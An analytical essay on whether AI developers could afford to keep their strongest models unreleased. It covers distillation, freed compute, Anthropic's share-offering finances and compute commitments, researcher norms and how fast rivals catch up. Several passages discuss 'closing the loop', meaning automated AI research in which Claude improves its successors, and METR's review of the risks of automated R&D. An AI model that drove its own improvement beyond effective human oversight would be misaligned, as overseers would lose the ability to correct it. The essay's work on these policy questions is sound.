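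In 2025, Meta distilled an unreleased model, Llama 4 Behemoth, into a smaller one, Maverick, and released Maverick's weights. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them to process each token, while Maverick used 17 billion. Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced the Llama 4 family that April. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release because staff doubted that it was enough of an improvement. Meta wasn't holding Behemoth back for safety, but the case still shows that the technique is practical. It doesn't show that the technique makes money, because Meta gave Maverick away.

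Whether distillation is worthwhile depends partly on how much computation the teacher model needs. Running Behemoth, the teacher, on one token takes about 576 billion operations, whereas training Maverick, the student, on the same token takes about 102 billion. If Meta had used the finished Behemoth to make predictions for all of Maverick's training text, that would have taken more than five times as much computation as training Maverick. Meta avoided most of this extra computation by distilling while Behemoth was still in training, when it had to make those predictions anyway.

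Training Behemoth still took about 17 times as much compute per token as training Maverick, which is a lot for one better student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation is a good use of compute if the teacher already exists or will have several students. A developer that would have to train a new teacher for a single student generally does better to train the student directly.

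Distillation is therefore a good use for a large model that a company already has and can't release, but a weaker reason to train the next one. The reason is stronger for a company that sells many small models to many customers. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, also from 2025, describes distillation as the standard method for the smaller models in that family. But the company has to be able to sell the students, and if a teacher's dangerous abilities pass to them, a rule against releasing the teacher might have to cover them too.

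### Chips that no longer serve customers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on serving users and the rest on research and training. If OpenAI had served no users but kept all its chips, it would have had about 40% more compute for research and training. A company that used half its chips to serve customers would have doubled its research and training compute by doing the same.

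Those are upper limits. A company that holds back its newest model usually keeps selling the older ones, which customers will use instead. Holding back the new model therefore frees only the extra chips it would have needed.

Researchers seem to find uses for spare chips quickly. On August 7, 2026, after early evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined work on it to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models used about a quarter of the total compute for this work before the restriction, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

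This was a single week, and researchers already had the chips. Chips that serve customers could be harder to move to pretraining, since large runs need thousands of closely connected chips. Reinforcement learning is more flexible because much of it is inference. Either way, spare chips help only a developer that already wants to train more models and can keep paying for the hardware.

### Results that outsiders can check

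In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. OpenAI says its results that year included advances on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. A company can use results like these to show what a model can do without releasing it.

Mathematics suits this purpose unusually well. OpenAI published many of the proofs in a formal version that a computer can check step by step, so other people can confirm a theorem without access to the model that proved it, whereas they would have to take the model's benchmark scores on trust. Some of the written arguments needed correcting. The Rundown AI reports that on October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined one argument and work that depended on it, and revised 14 others.

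The value of the results to the company is harder to estimate. A theorem earns almost nothing directly, but it can help persuade investors and recruits that a company has a stronger model than any on the market. Investors also look at revenue and products, so nobody can tell how much of their money the mathematics has brought in. A company could own other discoveries, such as drugs and materials, and sell them without selling the model, but these take years of testing, and the next training run has to be funded now.

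### "Closing the loop" in Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage at which agents can build and train models themselves, so that Claude could keep improving later versions of itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the steps so far, from engineers copying short pieces of code from a chatbot to agents delegating hours of work to other agents. The company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

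Anthropic also has an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index, so these figures deserve some caution.

Closing the loop is also part of Anthropic's case to investors. The company applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concludes that closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if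 it doesn't manage this.

Suppose two companies start with equally good models, and one of them automates its research and improves twice as fast. After a year, the slower company is selling a model as good as the one its rival had six months earlier. Customers who want the best model leave, and the slower company has less money to spend on catching up. By this reasoning, a company can't skip automation, however well its current products sell.

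But the argument depends on the company continuing to sell models. Anthropic needs to close the loop because it expects to compete for customers. That expectation gives it a strong reason to use each new model in-house before release, but a much weaker one to keep training models that it could never release.

Anthropic amended the filing on November 2. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report that translates parts of the new text, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the level of AI-driven acceleration for which its safety policy sets special rules. It based this warning on internal measurements and expectations for its next generation of models, and said that no existing model had reached that level. It also admitted that it had noticed an earlier large acceleration in its own research only after it happened. It said it did not intend to let Claude design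 frontier models autonomously without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

凤凰网 notes that sceptics may read such warnings as promotion, since a company selling shares has an interest in sounding close to a breakthrough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the warnings some support. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

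### Does a model need outside users to improve?

In-house use may not be able to replace release, partly because a developer doesn't know in advance what people will ask of a model or where it will fail them. A developer's staff are mostly engineers and researchers, who won't ask many questions about leases, lesson plans or tax returns. User reactions matter most for questions like these because no automatic test can tell a good answer from a bad one.

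OpenAI's early experience supports this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of GPT-3 trained largely on requests that customers had sent through OpenAI's API. People rated the outputs, and the researchers trained the models to produce the kind that raters preferred. Raters liked the answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version better than those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Versions trained on public collections of academic language tasks did worse on customers' requests because those collections didn't resemble what customers wanted.

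The same experiment also shows that a small amount of outside use can be enough. It needed only tens of thousands of requests, which a developer could now collect through a limited release or by hiring people in the relevant professions. The developer can also learn from customers who use its older models, but people don't bring a model tasks they know it will fail, so their use yields little data on what only the newer model can do.

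For AI research, the developer's own staff are the real users. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Each intervention leaves a record of an expert noticing and correcting a mistake, which the company could train on. Research judgment is hard to test automatically, and OpenAI's researchers find that their agents lack it, so this feedback could be some of the most useful the company has.

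Developers therefore need outside users more for improving their products than for scaling their models. A company that kept its models in-house for years would probably end up with one that was excellent at AI research but clumsy at many other tasks. That would hurt the company if it later wanted to sell the model to the public, but it wouldn't stop the model from helping to train a larger one.

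### Does compute limit the gain?

Chip supply may also limit the gains from in-house use, because researchers need chips to run the experiments they learn from. If a company can run only 100 experiments a week, agents that propose 1,000 don't make it learn ten times as fast. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

But agents can also help a company get more from the same chips. If they choose better experiments, and the share that produces something useful rises from 10% to 20%, the company gets twice as many useful results from the same compute. They can also catch a fault in a training run before it wastes a week of compute, and checking training runs is one of the things OpenAI's agents do best. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Lorica reports that METR also found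 no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Historical data don't settle how far this can go. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used figures from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. One version of their analysis found that it could do so easily, but another, which accounted for how the size of a useful experiment grows with the size of frontier models, found that extra labour was of little use without extra compute. The second version seems more relevant here, since some methods show their value only in large runs.

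If compute were scarce, agents would speed up research less, but each chip freed from serving customers would be more useful to researchers. The shortage could also hold back the largest training runs, because they compete with experiments for the same hardware. A company might get much better at AI research and still choose, for a while, to use its chips for thousands of small experiments instead of one large run.

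### Which gains would keep a developer scaling?

Of these gains, only faster research gives a developer much reason to train a larger model that it plans to keep in-house. Distillation helps only if the developer can sell the distilled model, and spare chips make scaling cheaper but don't make it worthwhile. Scientific results may attract investors for a time, but most will eventually want the business to earn money.

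How long faster research could sustain scaling depends on whether the company expects to release a model eventually. If it plans to release a later, safer one, each withheld model brings it closer to future sales, so it has a reason to keep scaling for as long as it can find the money. Faster research is worth much less to a company that never expects to release anything, because better models would mostly help it build even better ones that nobody could buy.

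Part of the toy model's in-house value of 0.6 therefore depends on selling better models later. If that part is two-thirds, a permanent ban on release leaves only 0.2, and the developer chooses 4% of its normal compute instead of 36%. Delaying release by a few months preserves nearly all of the in-house value.

A company permanently banned from releasing a model would have to earn money from the model's work, such as drugs it designed or software it wrote, or find backers who wanted very powerful AI for reasons other than profit. Governments and a few very rich founders might pay on those terms. For everyone else, in-house use is a reason to keep scaling only while a release still seems likely.

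## How far does the money for larger models depend on releases?

In-house use can make a larger model worth training, but developers still have to pay for it, and they commit much of the money to chips and power long before they need them. Anthropic is the best case for tracing the source of that money because its Form S-1, the filing for its share sale, sets out its accounts in detail.

### From sales to research

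The November 2 amendment added third-quarter results. The figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, except the first-quarter figures, which are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
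| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

In the third quarter of 2025, revenue had been only $1.4 billion.

Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Its sales were $16.3 billion, which left $13.9 billion after the cost of serving customers, more than enough to pay for all the research computing. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers, it would have had only about 25% more compute for research, and no income from sales to pay for it.

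The split may be less lopsided than that. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) gives a total compute cost of $5.6 billion for the second quarter and suggests that spending on compute was below revenue in the first. The half-year total would then be less than $10.3 billion, so Kahn's research figure probably includes some other costs.

Customers, rather than investors, have paid for most of what Anthropic has spent so far. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it. The $10 billion it has used is less than it now earns from customers in two months.

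Anthropic's revenue has only recently exceeded its spending on compute. Tully reports that the company took in 67 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. At that point, half the revenue would still have covered the compute bill. A developer at the earlier stage needs investors to pay for every new model, while one at the later stage could lose many of its customers before drawing on its savings, provided its compute bill stayed the same.

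### Chips ordered before the sales

Anthropic's compute bill is about to grow several times over. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. It had booked too little for the third quarter of 2026, so it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. That purchase was the main reason for the quarter's operating loss.

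Mowshowitz put Anthropic's long-term compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. The total had reached $900.9 billion by the amendment of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The rest runs to 2045. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

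The $70.7 billion is about three times Anthropic's annualised compute spending in the second quarter. Part of it is for equipment that will last for years. Anthropic used to rent nearly all its hardware, but it now also plans to buy chips and install them in data centres that other companies run. Tully notes that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. By buying chips instead of renting them, Anthropic pays a larger share of the cost upfront.

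Withholding a model would affect this spending after a long lag. If Anthropic had held back a model in September 2026, the chips for the following year would already have been on order. The lost sales would have affected the contracts it signed next, for chips arriving between late 2027 and early 2028. There would probably be no visible effect on training compute in the months after a withheld release.

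Expected revenue matters more for funding larger models than last month's revenue. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. Under this kind of planning, even a modest chance of restraint in releasing models is important.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects next year's revenue to fall anywhere between $100 billion and $200 billion, with every figure equally likely. The average is $150 billion and the 10th percentile is $110 billion. A norm of restraint adds a 15% chance that the company will have to withhold its best model and earn only $70 billion. Average revenue falls by 8%, to $138 billion, but the 10th percentile falls by 36%, to $70 billion. The company would order far fewer chips, even though it would probably never have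 to withhold a model.

If this is right, a credible norm could slow scaling more than withholding any single model would, even before any company withholds one. It would most affect companies that plan cautiously. A company that plans for the average outcome would cut its orders by only about 8%, and one that plans for the best case wouldn't cut them at all.

### How long could Anthropic keep scaling?

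A delay of a few months would make little difference once the contracts exist. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). If Anthropic had withheld a new model for the last quarter of the year, and revenue had fallen by 10% instead of growing by another 47%, it would have taken in about $10 billion less, around 4% of the money available to it.

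A rough calculation of how much longer it could go on assumes that Anthropic pays the $70.7 billion it owes in the first year, then $117 billion a year, the average for its remaining commitments through 2030. It also assumes that Anthropic spends $20 billion a year on staff and everything else, the rate in the second quarter of 2026, and receives no new loans or investment.

| Revenue while Anthropic withholds its newest models | Money lasts, without the share sale | Money lasts, with the share sale |
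|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate, $68 billion a year | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |
| Falls to half that rate, $34 billion a year | 1.9 years | 2.7 years |
| Falls to zero | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |

In every case Anthropic would receive all the chips it had ordered, so its training runs could keep growing until the money ran out. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. Cancelling a training run wouldn't reduce that bill, so the commitments weaken the financial case for cutting back on training.

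The last column is somewhat generous. Anthropic would receive nothing from any shares that existing shareholders sell in the offering, and lenders could withdraw the credit line when the company needed it. On the other hand, Anthropic could save money by hiring fewer people or doing without short-notice compute, which alone cost $5.0 billion in one quarter.

Older models might support the first row for a few months, but probably not for years. Rijo reports that Anthropic's "net revenue retention" is about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Spending that rises so fast can presumably fall fast too, especially if a rival has a better model. Deutscher reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, announced in late October, already beat Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual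 discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue, equal to 5% of its second-quarter sales. A company with only old models to sell would have to cut prices further.

Lost sales alone would therefore not force Anthropic to stop for at least a year, and probably two or three, which is long enough to train several new models.

### Bills that favour a release

The same commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to release what it trains. Its customers have committed to little future spending. In June 2026 they had signed up for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic hadn't yet delivered, according to Kahn, which is less than two months' sales at the third-quarter rate. Many of the contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic concludes in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

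Under the table's assumptions, Anthropic's sales would have to run about a third above their third-quarter rate to cover the first year's bills, and about twice the third-quarter rate to cover the bills from October 2027. Sales growing 10% a quarter would double in less than two years, but a company that couldn't release better models might not grow at all.

Pressure to release a model would rise sharply as a company's cash ran down. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports a warning that missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others, speed up debt repayments and endanger access to computing infrastructure. A company with $200 billion in the bank could wait for a safety test to finish, but if one with three months' money left did so, it might lose its data centres, including those it needs to train the next model.

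Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Neither Mills nor Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes a separate warning about income lost by withholding a model. The closest warning Nolan reports is that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models could lead customers to "delay or forgo" purchases. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

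Shareholders can't simply vote for a release, because one special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. But they can sell their shares, and if the share price fell, Anthropic would get less for any new shares. That matters because its existing cash covers only a fraction of its commitments.

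Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes what might be an early sign of commercial pressure. In September, shortly before it expected to publish its IPO filing, Anthropic announced that its new models would interrupt users less often. It promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. But better safeguards also produce fewer false alarms, so the change didn't necessarily make the models more dangerous.

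A company that wanted to stop training but couldn't cancel its contracts might be able to rent out its chips. For example, SpaceX, which trains its own AI models, has a computing deal with Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Renting out chips would relieve the financial pressure on a company that showed restraint, but the customer could well be a rival training a larger model.

### Selling to a few customers

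A developer can still earn some income from a model it releases only to selected customers. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. They included about a dozen launch partners, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, then its best public model.

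Anthropic probably earned very little from Glasswing at first. Partners would have used up their free usage before paying anything, and that usage was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at list prices. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*, bringing the total to around 200. If each had then spent $10 million a year on the model, Anthropic would have earned $2 billion a year, about 3% of its annualised third-quarter revenue.

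A wider limited release could bring in much more revenue. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had spent over $10 million. A company could check the identity and purpose of 11,900 large customers far more easily than those of millions of individuals.

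High prices can also make up for some of the lost sales. Suppose a limited release reaches customers who would account for 10% of a model's normal use, and they pay twice the normal price. The developer then keeps 20% of the value it would normally get from customers. In the toy model, a developer that normally gets 80% of its value from customers would choose 13% of its normal training compute, compared with 4% if it released nothing. That is still a very large cut, so a Glasswing-sized programme can't replace public sales for long.

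The scarcity that supports such prices may not last either. According to LeoDex, Anthropic has warned that competitors could release similar models within 6 to 12 months. If they do, customers outside the programme could buy from them, and customers inside it would have less reason to pay extra.

Anthropic soon released a Mythos-class model to the public. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its safety guardrails. Selling a strong model publicly while blocking some dangerous requests brings in far more income than limiting it to 200 organisations. Developers therefore have a financial incentive to look for safeguards that permit a release, rather than keep such models in-house or stop training them.

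### What investors and customers did in 2026

Investors do not seem to have minded a temporary restriction. Anthropic was valued at about $380 billion in April, when it declared Mythos too dangerous for public release. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) thought the decision "could pay off in the long run". By the end of May, with Mythos still in limited release, the valuation had reached $965 billion, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Files for an IPO*, and investors had put in another $65 billion.

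Restraint probably wasn't the reason. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, which would have attracted investors anyway, and the $380 billion valuation may already have been out of date in April. Investors also learned from the Mythos announcement that Anthropic had a model well ahead of anything on the market, and at the start of June the company expected to release models of that class within weeks. They were therefore paying for a delayed product rather than one that would never go on sale.

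The share sale in November provides a slightly harder test. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, although it wasn't slowing development broadly. Three months later, investors bought its shares in record quantities. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, even as US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By then, though, Anthropic had Fable 5 and several other new models to sell, so investors still haven't had to value a leading AI company that can't sell anything close to its best models.

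Customers' behaviour is even harder to link to the withholding of models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, when Mythos was in limited release for most of the time, and by only 47% in the third, after Fable 5 went on sale. If access to the newest model were the main influence on sales, growth should have been faster in the third quarter.

Mowshowitz's other explanations for the slowdown are that users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that Fable had problems with customer data retention. Some people also think businesses use less AI in the summer. Price cuts account for part of the slowdown, but without that $600 million loss, growth would still have been only about 52%. Astra probably explains little of the slowdown in July and August, since OpenAI was still introducing it at the start of September.

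The rivalry with Astra suggests that customers will accept some safety measures if the model is good enough. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it, but Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic still struggled against OpenAI that quarter. That isn't strong evidence, but it fits the rest of the year, when the quality of the models on sale seems to have mattered more than what a company held back.

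### Companies with other sources of income

Other developers depend on releases to very different degrees. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to end the year with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion, and put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, some 70 times annual revenue. In late 2026, Anthropic's commitments were about 13 times its annual revenue. A long release delay in late 2025 would have put OpenAI under much more pressure than Anthropic faced in late 2026, although OpenAI's revenue and plans have changed since then.

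Google and Meta could go much longer without releasing new models. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in just over $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and put about $91 billion into capital spending. Meta took in about $201 billion, nearly all of it from advertising, and put about $72 billion into capital spending. Neither has to sell access to a new model to pay for the next one. Their shareholders might eventually object to spending on unreleased models, but both companies could use those models to improve their advertising and other products.

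A norm of restraint would therefore put the most financial pressure on companies that depend on selling models. If that pressure slowed OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta could keep training and might catch up or pull ahead. Google would have some exposure too, because Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on its cloud. If Anthropic could no longer sell its best models, it would have less money to pay Google for the chips it uses there.

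## How does holding models back change the incentives of researchers and rival laboratories?

Google and Meta could pay for larger models without releasing any, but they would still need good researchers who wanted to build them and managers who saw a reason to hurry. Releases earn researchers recognition and show managers at rival laboratories what they have to match, and sometimes how to match it.

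### Credit for large models

Researchers get credit for results that other people notice, and scale is a reliable way to produce them. Larger models often set records on well-known benchmarks, and those records are easy to recognise. A model that thousands of people build on brings its makers even more attention, because later papers keep citing it. Ambitious researchers therefore have a reason to join the laboratories with the most compute.

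A norm against release would remove less of this credit if the laboratory could still publish its methods and results. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier of how models like GPT-3 spread, found that developers published their training methods and settings in every case it examined, but published the models themselves much less often. Researchers could therefore become known for a large model that nobody outside their company had. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 earn credit in a similar way.

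Researchers would lose little recognition under a norm of withholding only models. They would lose more if the norm also covered papers, and laboratories would probably have to compensate them with higher pay or more compute.

Competition has already removed some of the credit researchers get for publishing. Suppose a team can publish three early results immediately or hide them until it has a finished product. Publishing would help a rival, so hiding the results raises the team's chance of finishing first from 50% to 60%. But if the team hides them and the rival finishes first, the rival gets all the credit.

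If early results carry 75% of the credit, a team that publishes them earns 75 points plus half of the remaining 25, or 87.5, while a team that hides them earns 60. If the finished product carries 90%, publishing earns only 55 and hiding still earns 60. Academic science is closer to the first case, but frontier AI has moved towards the second because most of the money comes from selling the finished model. Rethink Priorities predicted in 2022, with 70% confidence, that the leading developers would publish less, and Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's 2026 report suggest it was right. A safety norm can therefore take away less of the credit for publishing than it could have in 2019.

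### Disapproval of large training runs

Researchers could also deliberately treat reckless scaling as disreputable. AI research is a fairly small field in which people depend on each other for jobs, joint projects and practical knowledge that never appears in papers. A laboratory that lost other researchers' respect might get fewer applicants and collaborators and less of this knowledge, and investors might become warier of it.

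Disapproval takes little effort compared with lobbying for a law, and it is harder to evade. A company could get around a legal limit on parameters by storing each one more precisely or by combining many smaller models, but other researchers would see what it was doing. They could also direct their disapproval at the least careful laboratories, which would reduce the advantage those laboratories gained when others slowed down.

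One objection is that large models make too much money for disapproval to matter. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year, and if one company gave up a market like that, another would take it. Progress also doesn't depend on any single team, because neural networks often learn despite programming mistakes, and when one design stops improving, researchers can usually find another that works.

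Supporters of the norm can reply that making skilled staff scarcer would be enough, even if the profit motive remains. One early guess, which its author called wild, was that refusal by about a fifth of the researchers at major AI companies could delay advanced AI by five years.

That seems too high if the fifth of the staff who refuse have ordinary skills. If research output grows with the 0.6 power of the number of researchers, losing 20% of them leaves about 87% of the output, so ten years of progress would take about 11.4 years. The delay could be longer if the people who refused had rare skills. Rethink Priorities estimated that GPT-3 had a core team of 25 people, and ranked machine learning and engineering expertise as the second-largest obstacle to building similar models, after compute.

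Staff are probably less of a bottleneck now that agents do so much of the routine work, but people still supply most of the research judgment. Refusals by a few dozen people who choose research directions could therefore matter more than refusals by hundreds who write code.

A norm against unsafe releases directs disapproval at release rather than training, so a researcher can train the largest model in the world, leave it unreleased and be praised for being responsible. Disapproval of the training itself would slow scaling much more directly. More than a thousand AI company employees took this approach when they asked, in a 2026 letter, for ways to slow development itself.

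### How withholding a model advertises it

When a laboratory calls a model too dangerous to release, it also implies that the model is very capable. This may attract investors and job applicants, and may lead rivals to conclude that they need a larger model too.

GPT-3 provides the best evidence for the effect on rivals. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor speeding up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. Google's laboratories and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but did not know how useful it would be or how predictably larger models improved. Rethink Priorities estimated that without the papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, another developer would have needed about six months to discover either for itself, with a 90% range of one to 18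 months.

Interest in GPT-3 grew most when people with access to OpenAI's API started posting demonstrations, several weeks after the paper appeared. Even a limited release can therefore be very effective at publicizing what a model can do. A company that keeps its model entirely in-house can offer only its own claims and a few test results, which outsiders can dismiss as marketing.

A company would withhold more from rivals by keeping quiet about a model than by announcing it without releasing it. According to Rethink Priorities, OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher, a rival model, by about nine. Rethink Priorities thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models. But a company that says nothing also gives up the benefit of publicity with investors and recruits.

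The effect on rivals is probably smaller now than in 2020, because everyone at a leading laboratory already accepts that larger models can be better. Rivals can still learn from an announcement which new ability is within reach. That could help a manager argue for a bigger training run, even if the announcement was meant as a warning.

### What slowed the imitators of GPT-3

Cottier also estimated how much withholding by developers slowed imitators. The study covered nine models, seven of them similar to GPT-3 in design and at least about as capable. Cottier judged how long each project would have taken if other developers had published more or less, using public documents and consulting about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

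DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. Meta completed the first deliberate copy that was about as good, OPT-175B, after 23 months and let approved researchers download it. Compute was the main obstacle. Rethink Priorities estimated that GPT-3 cost about $49 million in compute, including experiments and failed attempts, and that OPT-175B cost about $6 million two years later.

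Smaller imitators depended more on what others published. The table compares Meta with EleutherAI, an independent research collective that tried to copy GPT-3 but produced a much smaller model.

| What other developers did | Imitator | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published GPT-3's training settings | EleutherAI | Saved one month | Zero to three months |
| Kept training code private | EleutherAI | Cost two months | One to six months |
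| Kept training code private | Meta | Cost two weeks | One to six weeks |
| Kept large datasets and the code to prepare them private | EleutherAI | Cost four weeks | One to ten weeks |

Published weights probably helped even less in building the most advanced models. By the time anyone could download something as good as GPT-3, Google and DeepMind had already built better models. The hard part of training a larger model was getting the compute and making thousands of chips work together, and the weights of a smaller model didn't help much with either. The weights mainly helped people who wanted to study an existing model or adapt it to a particular task.

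If this still holds, withholding weights slows followers but has little effect on the largest training runs. But Cottier finished the research in 2022, before laboratories relied on models to write their code. A rival with the weights of a leading model could now use it to help with its research, as well as study it. The estimates also cover only one kind of model and are mostly one researcher's judgments, as their wide ranges suggest.

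Rivals can eventually build an equivalent model even if they get nothing from the original developer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" lets everyone get a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead while older abilities spread. Withholding a model doesn't stop either effect and can only make rivals wait for the access effect.

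### Denying rivals a teacher

Distillation is the main way a release could help rivals more now than it did in 2020. A rival can distil a model without its weights by sending it many questions through the API and training its own model on the answers. At Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview of $125 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $1.25 million, very little compared with a frontier training run.

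Rivals cannot distil a model (train their own models on its outputs) if its developer uses it only in-house. A limited release makes distillation harder, because the developer can check who its customers are and what they ask for, while a delayed release only postpones it. Rivals can meanwhile distil the developer's older models, so they lose only the extra benefit of distilling the newer one.

Distillation mostly helps developers that are behind. A student model trained only on a teacher model's answers usually ends up somewhat worse than the teacher, so copying can close a gap but is unlikely to produce the next leading model.

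The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, roughly shows how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

The lag seems a little longer in cyber capabilities. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June. It matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, which puts it four to seven months behind. The institute's earlier tests had found a lag of six to ten months. By October, a later version, GLM 5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

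Some of these estimates of how far open models lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

The lag also accounts only for closed models that developers have released. If an open-weight model is four months behind the best public model, and the leading company's internal model is three months ahead of that public model, the open model is seven months behind the internal one. The lag doesn't show how long followers would take without help from the released models, because they could query them throughout.

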